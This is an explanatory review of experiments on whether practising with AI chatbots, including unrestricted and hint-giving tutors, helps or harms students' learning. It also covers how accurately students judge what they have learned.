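| Experiment | People | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Difference in SD | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
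| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is the best test of whether an accurate chatbot can do harm. The 95% interval for the harm runs from 0.03 to 0.36 SD, so it could be very small. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group still scored lower, at 78% compared with 85%. GPT-5 had the correct solutions, so wrong answers are not a plausible cause. This makes copying a more likely explanation of the Turkish result too, though GPT Base's errors may also have done some harm.

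One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice in both fraction experiments. People who worked it out by hand had solved it a few minutes before the test, but those who asked GPT-5 might not have done any of the steps. Anyone who submitted a wrong answer during practice then saw the correct solution, so the control group could also learn from its mistakes. People who submitted GPT-5's correct answers rarely had that chance.

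### Less skill or less effort?

A lower score on the final problems could mean that people had learned less or that they were trying less hard. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so some of the gap comes from problems the AI group didn't attempt. In all three experiments, the extra skipping could account for at most about half of the gap. The rest came from problems that people tried and got wrong.

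The evidence on giving up is weaker than the evidence on scores. The difference in skipping was only 3 percentage points in the second experiment and could easily be due to chance. It was larger in the first experiment, but the exclusion rule could have inflated both it and the gap in scores.

The reading experiment gives clearer evidence that people in the AI group gave up more. Liu and colleagues asked 201 people to read pairs of short texts and answer multiple-choice questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. After one pretest question, participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three alone. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as skipped, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

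The AI group skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the control group. It also got fewer right, and both differences remained when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. Five practice questions are unlikely to make an adult a much better reader, so learning probably doesn't explain the control group's higher scores. Lower effort in the AI group seems a better explanation than lost skill.

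Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more of a burden. They also suggest that people who rarely struggle through a problem never find out that they can. The experiments did not test either idea.

It is unclear how far this applies to the Turkish students. Liu and colleagues studied paid adults who had nothing to gain from a right answer, and tested them immediately after about ten minutes with GPT-5. The Turkish students were teenagers reviewing topics from their mathematics course, and their exam counted towards their grades, so they had a much stronger reason to keep trying. Their low scores are more likely to have come from learning less than from giving up.

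### Answer-seekers and hint-seekers

If copying causes the loss, people who ask a chatbot for hints should do better than people who ask for answers. At the end of their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used GPT-5. The table shows how each group performed. The pretest scores are each group's final score minus its average change.

| Main use of GPT-5 | People | Pretest solved | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
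|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Only the people who used GPT-5 to get answers did worse than the control group, while those who asked for hints did about the same. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, which suggests they began with similar skills.

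But people chose how to use GPT-5, so comparing them by how they used it can be misleading. In the table, the 37 people who did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, even though both groups practised in much the same way, without AI. Having access to a chatbot they did not use is very unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, and the three easy pretest problems were too few to reveal it. Answer-seekers scored 12 points below the control group, and the same kind of self-selection could explain much of that gap.

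To measure the effect of asking for answers, researchers need to vary how often people ask. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in an experiment with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without help. Some practised alone, and the rest had an AI assistant that offered guidance by default but gave the full answer when explicitly asked.

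People who practised with this assistant scored 62% on the final test, compared with 65% for those who practised alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of people with the basic version of the assistant ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said that getting answers was their main use. Liu and colleagues had told participants to feel free to ask for answers, which may have led more of them to do so. The less frequent requests for answers could explain why Maier and colleagues found no clear loss. Their experiment was also too small to detect a loss of 0.20 SD reliably, so the two results do not conflict.

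Maier and colleagues also randomly assigned some of the people who had the assistant to receive feedback after each problem. A short message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and prompted them to notice how well they understood the next problems. People who received this feedback asked for full answers on about 12% of problems, compared with 17% for those who didn't, and scored about 5 points higher on the final test. Both differences were significant in the preregistered one-sided tests, but the two-sided 95% interval for the difference in test scores just includes zero.

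This is better evidence that copying does harm than the comparison of answer-seekers and hint-seekers, because the feedback was assigned at random. However, the drop in copying seems too small to explain the whole gain. The feedback prevented about half a request for an answer per person over the nine problems counted, and added about a third of a correct answer on the six test problems. To explain the whole gain, each prevented request would have had to add about 0.7 of a correct answer. The prompts to think about one's own understanding may have helped directly, or the estimated gain may be too high by chance.

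The researchers also gave some people fewer points for a correct answer when they had relied more on the assistant. These people used it less but did not do better on the test. Discouraging people from using a chatbot may therefore not be enough, since some of the help they give up could have been useful.

Seeing a chatbot's solution does not always harm learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by about 2% with no help. This is consistent with the Turkish trial because the two experiments compared the chatbot with different alternatives. People who get stuck with no help may learn very little, so even a ready-made explanation can be an improvement. The Turkish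 control group had books, notes and a teacher's worked examples from a few minutes earlier, so the trial compared GPT Base with what students could learn from those.

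## Did the hint-giving tutor remove the harm?

GPT Tutor and GPT Base looked the same on screen and differed only in the prompt, the hidden instructions that the researchers sent to GPT-4 with a student's messages. GPT Tutor's longer prompt prevented most or all of the drop in exam scores that GPT Base caused. It is less clear which part of the prompt did this, or whether hint-giving tutors work as well elsewhere.

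### What was in the prompt

Bastani and colleagues published both prompts for one eleventh-grade practice problem, which asks for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The given line can be rewritten as y = (2/3)x + 5/3, so its slope is 2/3. Parallel lines have equal slopes, so the new line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

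The GPT Base prompt added only a few sentences of instructions to this problem. If a student typed "what is the answer?", GPT Base typically replied with a solution, ending in 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 if GPT-4 made no mistake. GPT Tutor typically replied to the same message with questions about what the student had done so far and where she was stuck.

The researchers wrote general rules for GPT Tutor that covered the most likely situations.

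| What the student did | What GPT-4 was supposed to do |
|---|---|
| Asked for help without showing any work | Ask for her work and what she was stuck on, and give no help until she explained |
| Made a mistake in one step | Point it out, explain why it was wrong, then clarify or give a hint |
| Kept struggling | Give more information, up to the next step of the solution |
| Asked for the full solution, or told GPT-4 to ignore its instructions | Refuse |
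| Gave a final answer | Tell her whether it was right, accepting equivalent forms |
| Gave a right answer without any guidance | Confirm it, then ask her to explain her solution |

Teachers at the school wrote the rest of the prompt separately for each problem. For the line problem, they supplied the answer in two equivalent forms, the steps that lead to it, and notes on common student mistakes. They instructed GPT-4 to ask a student who had not started what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2 because that was the number in front of x, GPT-4 was to warn her that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. If she noticed that the answer must look like 2x − 3y + c = 0, GPT-4 was to tell her she was right and that she still had to find c.

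Under these rules, students could still reach a right answer without fully understanding the problem. A hint could include the next step, so a student who kept asking could get much of the solution one step at a time. Students could also use GPT Tutor to check their answers, so they could keep revising or guessing until they got one right.

### How students' messages changed

Students took a while to get used to a chatbot that would not simply give them the answer. The table shows the three most common types of first message that GPT Tutor students sent in each session. A dash means a type was not among the top three.

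| Session | Pasted the question | Asked for the answer | Asked for help | Offered an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 6% | – | 27% |
| 2 | 19% | – | 37% | 8% |
| 3 | 19% | – | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | 13% | – | 22% | 24% |

In the first session, GPT Tutor students pasted the question nearly as often as GPT Base students did. By the fourth, they did so half as often, and they most often started by offering their own answer, such as "the answer is 456". GPT Base students still most often asked for the answer.

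Bastani and colleagues conclude that students learned to interact with GPT Tutor more substantively. The messages are consistent with that, but students may have just learned what GPT Tutor would respond to. The researchers call the requests for help a "template" and give a single wording, "can you help me figure out how to solve this problem?" Many students therefore seem to have sent the same sentence, which shows little about how hard they were thinking. Students who offered an answer could have worked it out or guessed.

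GPT Tutor students also sent more messages per problem than GPT Base students, and the number grew as they gained experience. The time between their first and last messages in a session averaged about two minutes (13%) longer than with GPT Base. Some of this extra activity was unavoidable, because a student who asked for the answer got a question back and had to write again.

### No loss on the exam, but no gain either

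GPT Tutor students' exam scores were almost the same as the control group's. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about −9% to +7% of the control average, so the trial detected no harm from GPT Tutor but can't rule out a loss about half as large as the 17% estimated for GPT Base.

GPT Tutor looks better when compared with GPT Base. Its students scored 0.18 SD higher in the main regression and 0.10 SD higher in the preregistered comparison. Guardrails of this kind clearly worked better than a plain chatbot in this school, though how much better is uncertain.

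More surprisingly, GPT Tutor did not raise exam scores above those of the control group, even though the students who used it had solved more than twice as much of the practice material half an hour earlier.

GPT Tutor's help during practice may explain why the gains did not carry over to the exam. A student who got a wrong slope found out at once and could fix it, and one who was stuck could ask for the next step. On the exam, students had to choose the method and catch their mistakes themselves. The guardrails prevented the loss in exam scores, but a teacher who judged students by their practice marks would have overestimated what they could do alone, and by more for GPT Tutor students than for GPT Base students.

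### Which part of the prompt mattered?

GPT Tutor withheld answers, had the correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, and could reliably confirm right answers. GPT Base had none of these features, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

Separating the effects of just two of the safeguards would take four versions of the chatbot, one for each combination of having the correct solutions or not and being barred from giving answers or not. The Turkish trial tested only GPT Base, which had neither safeguard, and GPT Tutor, which had both.

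The experiments by Liu and colleagues come close to testing correct solutions without withheld answers, because GPT-5 had the solutions and could give them away. Its users still did worse when working alone. Correct solutions therefore don't seem to be enough to protect learning, which suggests that withholding answers was an important part of GPT Tutor's prompt. This inference is weaker than a direct comparison within one trial because it combines results from Turkish teenagers and paid adults.

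The remaining combination is a chatbot that gives only hints and has no access to solutions. It would probably have done badly in 2023, because GPT-4 would often have based its hints on a wrong method. Newer models rarely get school problems like these wrong, so an answer key matters less now. The teachers' notes may still be useful, since a model that can solve a problem can't necessarily predict which mistakes a particular class will make.

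Alp Sungu has responded to the lack of an exam gain by saying that GPT Tutor was built with simple prompting and that better tutors may do more. The published prompt supports his first point. It is about a page long, and it describes the topic of the line problem as conditional propositions, apparently a leftover from a ninth-grade logic lesson.

One pattern in the trial's data also fits the second part. When Bastani and colleagues added GPT-4's error rates to their regression on individual problems, the estimates for GPT Tutor were:

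exam effect = 0.029 − 0.086 × L + 0.095 × A

Based on how often GPT Base's answers contained logical or arithmetic errors, GPT Tutor raised exam scores by an estimated 2.9 points on problems that GPT-4 could always solve unaided. It lowered them by an estimated 5.7 points on problems where GPT-4 always used a wrong method (a logical error), even though the prompt contained the correct solution. GPT-4 may have given poorer hints on problems it did not understand, in which case a stronger model would do better with the same prompt. But the interval for the effect of logical errors just includes zero, and those problems may have differed in other ways that made hints less useful.

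Guardrails also work only if students can't get around them. In the trial, a teacher and a member of staff watched the room to make sure students opened nothing else. At home, a student who asks for an answer and gets a question back can paste the problem into another chatbot.

### Changing the chatbot in programming courses

Later experiments have tested whether the way an AI tool helps students affects what they learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes identified six experiments, including the Turkish trial, that randomly steered students towards different uses of the same kind of AI. By their count, steering raised test scores in four.

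The experiment most like the Turkish trial took place in a programming course. In *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), a Technical University of Munich team led by Patrick Bassner compared Iris, an AI tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions, with ChatGPT and ordinary web resources. Students had 90 minutes for a Java exercise, and both AI groups scored higher on it than the control group.

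On a supervised test without AI, Contractor and Reyes found no significant difference from the control group for either Iris (−0.07 SD) or ChatGPT (−0.01 SD). ChatGPT did no measurable harm, so there was no loss for Iris to prevent. The researchers assigned 452 students to the three groups but analysed only 275, which weakens the comparison because exclusions on that scale can make randomly assigned groups less alike.

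Students in both AI groups reported less frustration, but only Iris increased intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake. The Technical University of Munich warns of a "comfort trap", in which ChatGPT makes progress feel smooth while students learn less. The motivation result gives some reason to prefer Iris, but the test scores give no sign that ChatGPT users learned less than Iris users.

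A smaller programming study outside the six found a pattern much closer to the Turkish one. Mayr (2026), in *Knowledge Markers*, describes how Sankaranarayanan tested whether novices could find and fix a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which parts of a program run, after AI support was suddenly switched off. Of the novices who had worked without AI, 18 of 26 succeeded, compared with 6 of 26 who had used AI without supervision and 16 of 26 who could use it only when they were able to explain what they intended to do.

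If the groups were alike at the start, requiring an explanation prevented most of the harm. The gap between 16 and 6 is hard to attribute to chance. But with so few people, a substantial loss is still possible despite the small gap between 16 and 18, as it is with GPT Tutor. Under this rule, students had to show that they knew what they wanted before they could use the AI, whereas GPT Tutor students had to show their work before they got a hint. Neither result shows whether a chatbot must also refuse to give the answer afterwards.

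### Telling students how to use the chatbot

The other four experiments left the AI tool as it was and changed what students did with it. This is cheaper than building a tutor, and a school can do it even when students choose their own chatbots.

Franco, Irmert and Isaksson tested a short piece of written advice on using ChatGPT to learn. Contractor and Reyes report that 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto, a constructed language few of them would have known, and then about 20 minutes of practice questions. One group could only browse the web, another could also use ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and the advice. Everyone then took a 15-question exam without AI and earned money for good results.

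The advice made students less likely to paste questions into ChatGPT, but it did not raise their exam scores. Students with ChatGPT alone scored 0.04 SD above the control group, and those who also had the advice scored 0.12 SD below it, a gap of about a quarter of a question. Neither difference was significant. Both ChatGPT groups attempted fewer practice questions than the control group, so time spent chatting may have offset any benefit from using the chatbot better.

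Advice appeared to work better in a real course. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two experiments in an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. Gallegos gave every student access to a version of ChatGPT he had built on ten semesters of the course's notes, problem sets and exams.

Before the midterm, Gallegos emailed a randomly chosen third of the students three times to encourage them to try the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but the emailed students' midterm scores were only 0.05 SD higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

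Before the final exam, Gallegos sent a new random half of the class three emails on how to use the assistant. The emails told students to treat it as a tutor and work through problems step by step, gave them prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and reminded them to check its answers. These students scored 0.22 SD higher on the final, and their pass rate rose by about 13 percentage points from 65%. Where he could separate question types, the gain came from open-response questions, with no detectable change in multiple-choice scores.

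The emails seem to have changed how students used the assistant. The share who reported using it fully as a tutor rose by 12 percentage points, from 34%. The effect of following the advice may be larger than 0.22 SD, because 35% of the control group also saw the advice, often through friends. Adjusting for this, Gallegos estimates a gain of 0.39 SD among students who saw the advice because of the emails.

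Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, but the evidence for both parts of that conclusion is weaker than a side-by-side comparison of the two experiments suggests. The 95% interval for the midterm effect runs from −0.17 to +0.28 SD and the interval for the final from +0.02 to +0.41 SD, so chance could explain the difference between the two effects. The advice also raised use of the assistant by 11 percentage points, the same as the encouragement had. Because 95% of the control group used some AI tool to study, the experiment compares guided with unguided use and can't show whether either is better than studying without AI.

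### Scripted questions and compulsory notes

The largest gain came from telling students exactly what to ask. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, taught students basic ideas in construction engineering from slides and then randomly assigned them to three groups to review the material. One group went back over slides, another asked an AI assistant whatever they liked, and the third used the same assistant but followed five steps in order: clarify, organize, integrate, differentiate and correct.

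For example, a student first asked the assistant to explain a concept in two or three simple sentences. She then asked for the concept's most important points in order, and finally for a real-world example that included its key features. The sequence comes from generative learning theory, the idea that people learn by selecting information, organizing it and connecting it to what they already know.

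Students who followed the steps scored about 2 to 3 points higher out of 18 on open-ended questions. Multiple-choice scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Contractor and Reyes convert the total scores to standard deviations (SD) and find that students who used the assistant freely scored 0.09 SD higher than students who used slides, while those who followed the five steps scored 0.86 SD higher.

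An effect that large from one review session needs confirmation, especially with only 95 students. The steps may also have given students practice in the kind of explanation that the open-ended questions required. Still, the result helps interpret the Turkish bundle, because this assistant supplied explanations, key points and examples without holding anything back. Students who requested these in a set order apparently learned more than those who asked freely, so a chatbot may not need to refuse requests if students learn to make better ones.

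The students' four tasks in these experiments differed considerably, and in the last one the extra work happened away from the chatbot. Kreijkes and colleagues had secondary-school students use a language model to help them understand texts, and required some of them to take notes as well. According to Contractor and Reyes, those who also took notes scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher on later tests than those who used only the model. Unlike copying an answer, taking notes gives students something to do with an explanation after they receive it.

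### How consistent are the gains?

The table compares the six experiments. All figures are differences in scores on tests taken without AI, measured in standard deviations (SD). A dash means that the experiment lacked a group needed for the comparison, or that Contractor and Reyes give no figure for it.

| What the guided group had | Unguided AI vs no AI | Guided AI vs no AI | Guided vs unguided AI |
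|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Tutor, mathematics | −0.19 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| Iris, programming | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Written advice, Esperanto | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Five set steps, construction engineering | +0.09 | +0.86 | +0.78 |
| Emailed advice, econometrics | – | – | +0.22 |
| Compulsory notes, reading | – | – | +0.13 to +0.14 |

Four gains out of six is encouraging, but the experiments tested quite different things. Only the GPT Tutor and Iris experiments changed how the chatbot behaved, and their results went in opposite directions. The other gains came from changing what students did, and the largest of these came from the smallest experiment, where chance affects the estimate most.

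The first column shows that, among the experiments that included a group without AI, only GPT Base caused a significant loss. The other chatbots did no clear harm even without guidance, so those experiments can show whether guidance increases learning, but not whether it prevents a reversal. The evidence that it does still comes mainly from the Turkish trial, with some support from Sankaranarayanan's study of 78 novices.

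### When hints are not enough

A tutor that gives hints but not answers can fail to help a student who doesn't understand the hints. Tutoring researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much help to give. Too much help removes the effort that produces learning, and too little leaves students stuck until they give up. In the Turkish experiment, students in the control group could at least turn to worked examples in their textbooks.

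Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, studied what happens at that point. They analysed 1,260 sessions in which students in a US university chemistry course planned solutions to problems with a tutor built on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Under its prompt, which was stricter than GPT Tutor's in some ways, the tutor was never to solve the problem and was to ask one question at a time in replies of no more than three sentences. After a wrong answer, it was supposed to give increasingly specific hints. The researchers found 6,630 messages in which students made a conceptual error, expressed uncertainty or asked for help.

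They first took 150 of these moments and generated new replies under three prompts. With no special restrictions, the tutor gave the answer directly in about half its replies. When told only not to give answers, it asked a follow-up question every time. With the full chemistry prompt, it gave a wider mix of replies, depending on the situation.

In the real sessions, questions seemed to help most when a student first got stuck. Each further turn she stayed stuck lowered the odds that her next message would be completely correct by 12.7%, so five more turns would roughly halve them. The longer she was stuck, the less useful questions became, while replies that directly addressed her error became more useful. When one of the tutor's scripted questions failed, repeating it led to a correct reply 28% of the time, compared with 40% when the tutor addressed the error.

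Students who quit early tended to quit while the tutor was still asking about concepts, before they reached any calculations. They may have known enough to make progress on the problem but not enough to give answers the tutor would accept.

Ahtisham and colleagues did not assign the tutor's replies at random, so differences between students and between problems could explain part of these results. Students who stay stuck for longer probably understand less, and the tutor may have addressed errors mainly when they were easy to identify. They also measured whether the student's next message was correct, which is closer to performance than to learning. A hint that nearly gives the answer away could lead to a correct next message but a poor exam score.

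The findings nevertheless suggest why the teachers' notes in GPT Tutor's prompt might have mattered. If a student said that the slope of 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 was 2, GPT-4 had an instruction to warn her about that specific mistake, so it did not have to keep asking what she knew about slopes. The general rules also allowed it to give more information if she still struggled. The chemistry tutor's prompt contained a similar rule, but the tutor still repeated questions that had not helped, so including such a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it well.

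### Guided tutors and ordinary teaching

GPT Tutor only matched ordinary practice, but a larger trial suggests that a guided tutor can do better. Google's LearnLM team ran the trial in Sierra Leone with Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that takes students through a problem step by step. According to Contractor and Reyes, the team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8 either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue with standard teaching. Students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final test without AI.

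A gain of that size is well above the interval for GPT Tutor, which ends at about +0.08 SD. The Sierra Leonean students had eight weeks with the tutor, while the Turkish students had only four practice periods. Gemini was also a newer model than GPT-4. The help the control group already had may matter just as much. Most of the Turkish students had private tutors, and a chatbot has more to add where students would otherwise get less help.

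The result warrants some caution because Google was testing its own product and the analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 students enrolled. The trial shows that lessons built around a guided tutor can beat ordinary lessons, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the guidance, because no group used Gemini without Guided Learning.

Human tutoring is a more demanding comparison. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or no tutoring. Students took one test before the session and another, with different questions, afterwards. Those with AI tutors improved as much as those with human tutors. The researchers had given the AI tutors little guidance on how to teach, and expected better prompts to make the tutors more effective. This supports Sungu's view that such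 tutors can do better than GPT Tutor's exam result, at least on a test taken straight after the lesson.

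## Did the students notice that they had learned less?

Students in the Turkish trial answered a short survey about the session at the end of each exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude from the answers that students were too optimistic about what the chatbots had done for them. This would matter outside the trial too, because students who study at home decide for themselves how to use a chatbot and have no control group to show them if they are learning less. The survey supports the conclusion better for GPT Tutor than for GPT Base.

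### Five questions after each exam

| What the researchers asked | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How much the student had learned from the whole class session | Five, from "nothing at all" to "a great deal" |
| How well she had done on the exam | Five, from "very poorly" to "excellent" |
| How long the exam problems had taken her | Six five-minute bands, up to 30 minutes |
| How useful the practice had been for solving the exam problems | Five, from "ineffective" to "effective" |
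| How many minutes of exam time she would give up to have the chatbot's help | Six five-minute bands, up to 30 minutes |

The researchers compared the groups' answers, adjusting for the same factors as they had for the scores, such as previous marks and teacher. For the two questions answered in minutes, they replaced each band with its midpoint, so "5–10 min" counted as 7.5 minutes, and ran an ordinary regression.

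The other three questions have ordered answers, but the step from "a little" to "moderately" may not be the same size as the step from "quite a lot" to "a great deal". For these the researchers used an ordered probit model, which assumes that each student has an underlying feeling on a continuous scale and that the answer they choose depends on which thresholds that feeling has passed. The model estimates the thresholds and how far each chatbot shifted the feeling, measured in standard deviations of the feeling among otherwise similar students. If half the control group rated their exam "average" or better, for example, a shift of 0.13 would raise that share to about 55%.

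The table shows how each AI group's answers differed from the control group's, with standard errors in brackets.

| Question | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the session | −0.08 (0.08) | +0.07 (0.06) |
| Did well on the exam | −0.02 (0.08) | +0.13 (0.06) |
| Found the practice useful | +0.11 (0.08) | +0.27 (0.06) |
| Minutes spent on the exam problems | −0.1 (0.8) | +1.0 (0.4) |
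| Exam minutes they would give up for the chatbot | +2.2 (0.7) | +3.7 (0.6) |

Despite their lower exam scores, GPT Base students did not rate their learning or their exam performance significantly lower than the control group did. GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance higher than the control group did, although the two groups' scores were nearly the same. They also found the practice more useful.

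Students in both AI groups would have given up more of the 30-minute exam than control students to have a chatbot's help. (The preprint's text puts the figure for GPT Base at about 2.5 minutes, but the estimate in its table is 2.245.)

### Could the survey have shown that students noticed?

GPT Base students might have noticed that they had learned less, and the survey might have been too imprecise to detect it. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that they were confident.

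Students whose average the previous year was 10 points higher (out of 100) scored about 13 points higher on the exam and rated their exam performance 0.25 higher on the survey scale. At that rate, students who were fully aware of a 5.4-point loss on the exam would rate themselves roughly 0.10 lower. The 95% interval for GPT Base's effect on self-ratings runs from −0.17 to +0.13, which includes both −0.10 and zero, so the students may have been fully aware of how they had done or not aware at all.

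This benchmark is crude, because students with good marks may rate themselves highly out of habit. But if so, the exam loss alone would lower self-ratings by less than 0.10, and the survey would be even less able to detect the drop. The results for perceived learning are no clearer. The same calculation predicts a drop of about 0.04, and the estimated drop was 0.08.

It would also have been hard for any student to notice that she had learned less. The average loss was only about a fifth of a problem per exam, and students in the GPT Base group couldn't see how they would have done after practising with only their books. The first question also covered the whole session, including the teacher's review, which was the same for everyone.

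The evidence that GPT Tutor students were overconfident is stronger. By the same conversion, they rated their exams as if they had scored about 7 points higher than the control group, while their actual scores were 0.4 points lower. However, the interval for that perceived gain runs from about 1 to 13 points, and it is probably too narrow because the researchers did not account for students being in the same classes in the standard errors for the three rating questions.

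*Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, an article from the researchers' business school (Knowledge at Wharton), adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. The preprint's survey table can't confirm this because it does not separate students by previous marks.

The question about giving up exam time is a poor measure of how much students thought they had learned. Both chatbots had raised practice scores, so anyone who wanted a better grade had good reason to want a chatbot in the exam too, and students who knew they had learned nothing might have wanted one most.

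The answers are also hard to compare across groups. The researchers asked students who had not used the trial's chatbot about ChatGPT instead, which some may not have known well. The lowest band was 0–5 minutes, so a student who would give up nothing counted as giving up 2.5 minutes. Nearly a fifth of the answers are missing.

### When better teaching feels worse

Bastani and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar mismatches between perceived and actual learning. They cite *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), which compared lectures with active learning in an experiment with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In active learning, students try to solve problems themselves during class.

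The researchers randomly split the students in each course between two rooms for two class meetings. In the first, on static equilibrium, one room had active learning and the other had a lecture. In the second, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods. Students in both rooms received the same handouts and saw the same solutions. In the active room, they first attempted each problem in small groups, while in the lecture they filled in the answers as the instructor worked through the problems. After each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question multiple-choice test written by a researcher who had not seen the course materials.

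Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after active classes but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower.

Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that students mistake the ease of following an explanation for learning. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students who rated the instructor as effective also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers accounted for that rating, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. This last result is weakened by the fact that both ratings came from the same survey, since a student who enjoyed a class may have marked it up on every question.

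The researchers also argue that beginners are poor judges of their own learning because they lack the knowledge to spot their mistakes. Consistent with this, feelings of learning correlated more strongly with test scores among students who already knew more physics.

Later studies of active learning have had mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. That study compared existing courses, so other differences between them could explain the gap. In a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have a degree,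 may be better at judging their own learning.

GPT Tutor had a higher estimate than GPT Base on every rating in the Turkish survey. If fluency explained the ratings, GPT Base should have done better, because it gave complete solutions on request, while GPT Tutor answered questions with more questions. Students who used GPT Tutor may have judged the session by how well practice had gone, or they may have liked being told when an answer was right. The Turkish trial therefore resembles the Harvard experiment only in that students' ratings did not match their test scores.

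### Feeling of learning with an unrestricted chatbot

A closer comparison comes from *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024), which reports two laboratory experiments at a German university. Students, most of them new to Python, spent 45 minutes on an introductory course with 24 exercises. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and let them ask it anything. Everyone took a 20-question test before the course and a similar one afterwards, both without AI, and then rated their learning progress on a five-point scale.

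The chatbot had no significant effect on test scores in either experiment. But in an exploratory analysis of all 176 students, those with the chatbot rated their progress 0.34 points higher than students without it who had improved by the same amount.

In the same analysis, a student's rating rose by about 0.15 points for each additional question she improved by between the two tests. Access to the chatbot therefore raised ratings about as much as improving by two more questions did. The average control student improved by between four and five questions.

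This is more direct evidence of overconfidence than the Turkish survey, because the researchers compared each student's rating with her own measured progress. It is still tentative, since the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044) and comes from one of several exploratory analyses.

Success in practice does not seem to explain the higher ratings. When Lehmann and colleagues also adjusted for the number of exercises each student had solved, the chatbot's effect on the ratings stayed the same. This is some evidence against the idea that GPT Tutor students judged their learning by their practice scores, although the Python students were older and had a different kind of chatbot.

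Two participants in the second experiment wrote that they had learned nothing because they had relied too much on the chatbot to solve the exercises.

Students may also lose track of how much of their work comes from the AI. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, asked 342 Chinese undergraduates to answer reasoning questions, then let two-thirds of them consult ChatGPT before giving a final answer. Consulting ChatGPT made students more confident, and those who used it without further guidance accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations. When Ren added a short prompt to reflect before the final answer, students accepted 40% of the wrong recommendations and estimated their reliance on ChatGPT more accurately. The experiment measured decisions made with AI available, so it can't show whether reflection would make students better judges of what they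 have learned.

### What students expect AI to do for them

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate the effect of the AI itself, rather than how much they had learned. They had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the US, study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and randomly chose which students could use AI. A week later, everyone took a ten-question test without AI. Each student then guessed their own score and what it would have been in the other group, and made the same guesses for other students.

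| | Students forbidden AI | Students allowed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guess of own score | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Guessed effect of AI on own score | +25.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Guessed effect of AI on others' scores | +14.2 points | +11.2 points |

Being allowed to use AI raised scores by 3.9 points. Students who had studied without it expected a gain more than six times as large, while those allowed to use it guessed close to the actual figure on average.

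Experience with AI may not correct people's beliefs about it. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI at the time, so most of the students who overestimated its effect probably had plenty of experience with it. About 30% of those allowed AI in the experiment did not use it, and they could reasonably answer that it had made no difference to them, which would lower the group's average guess.

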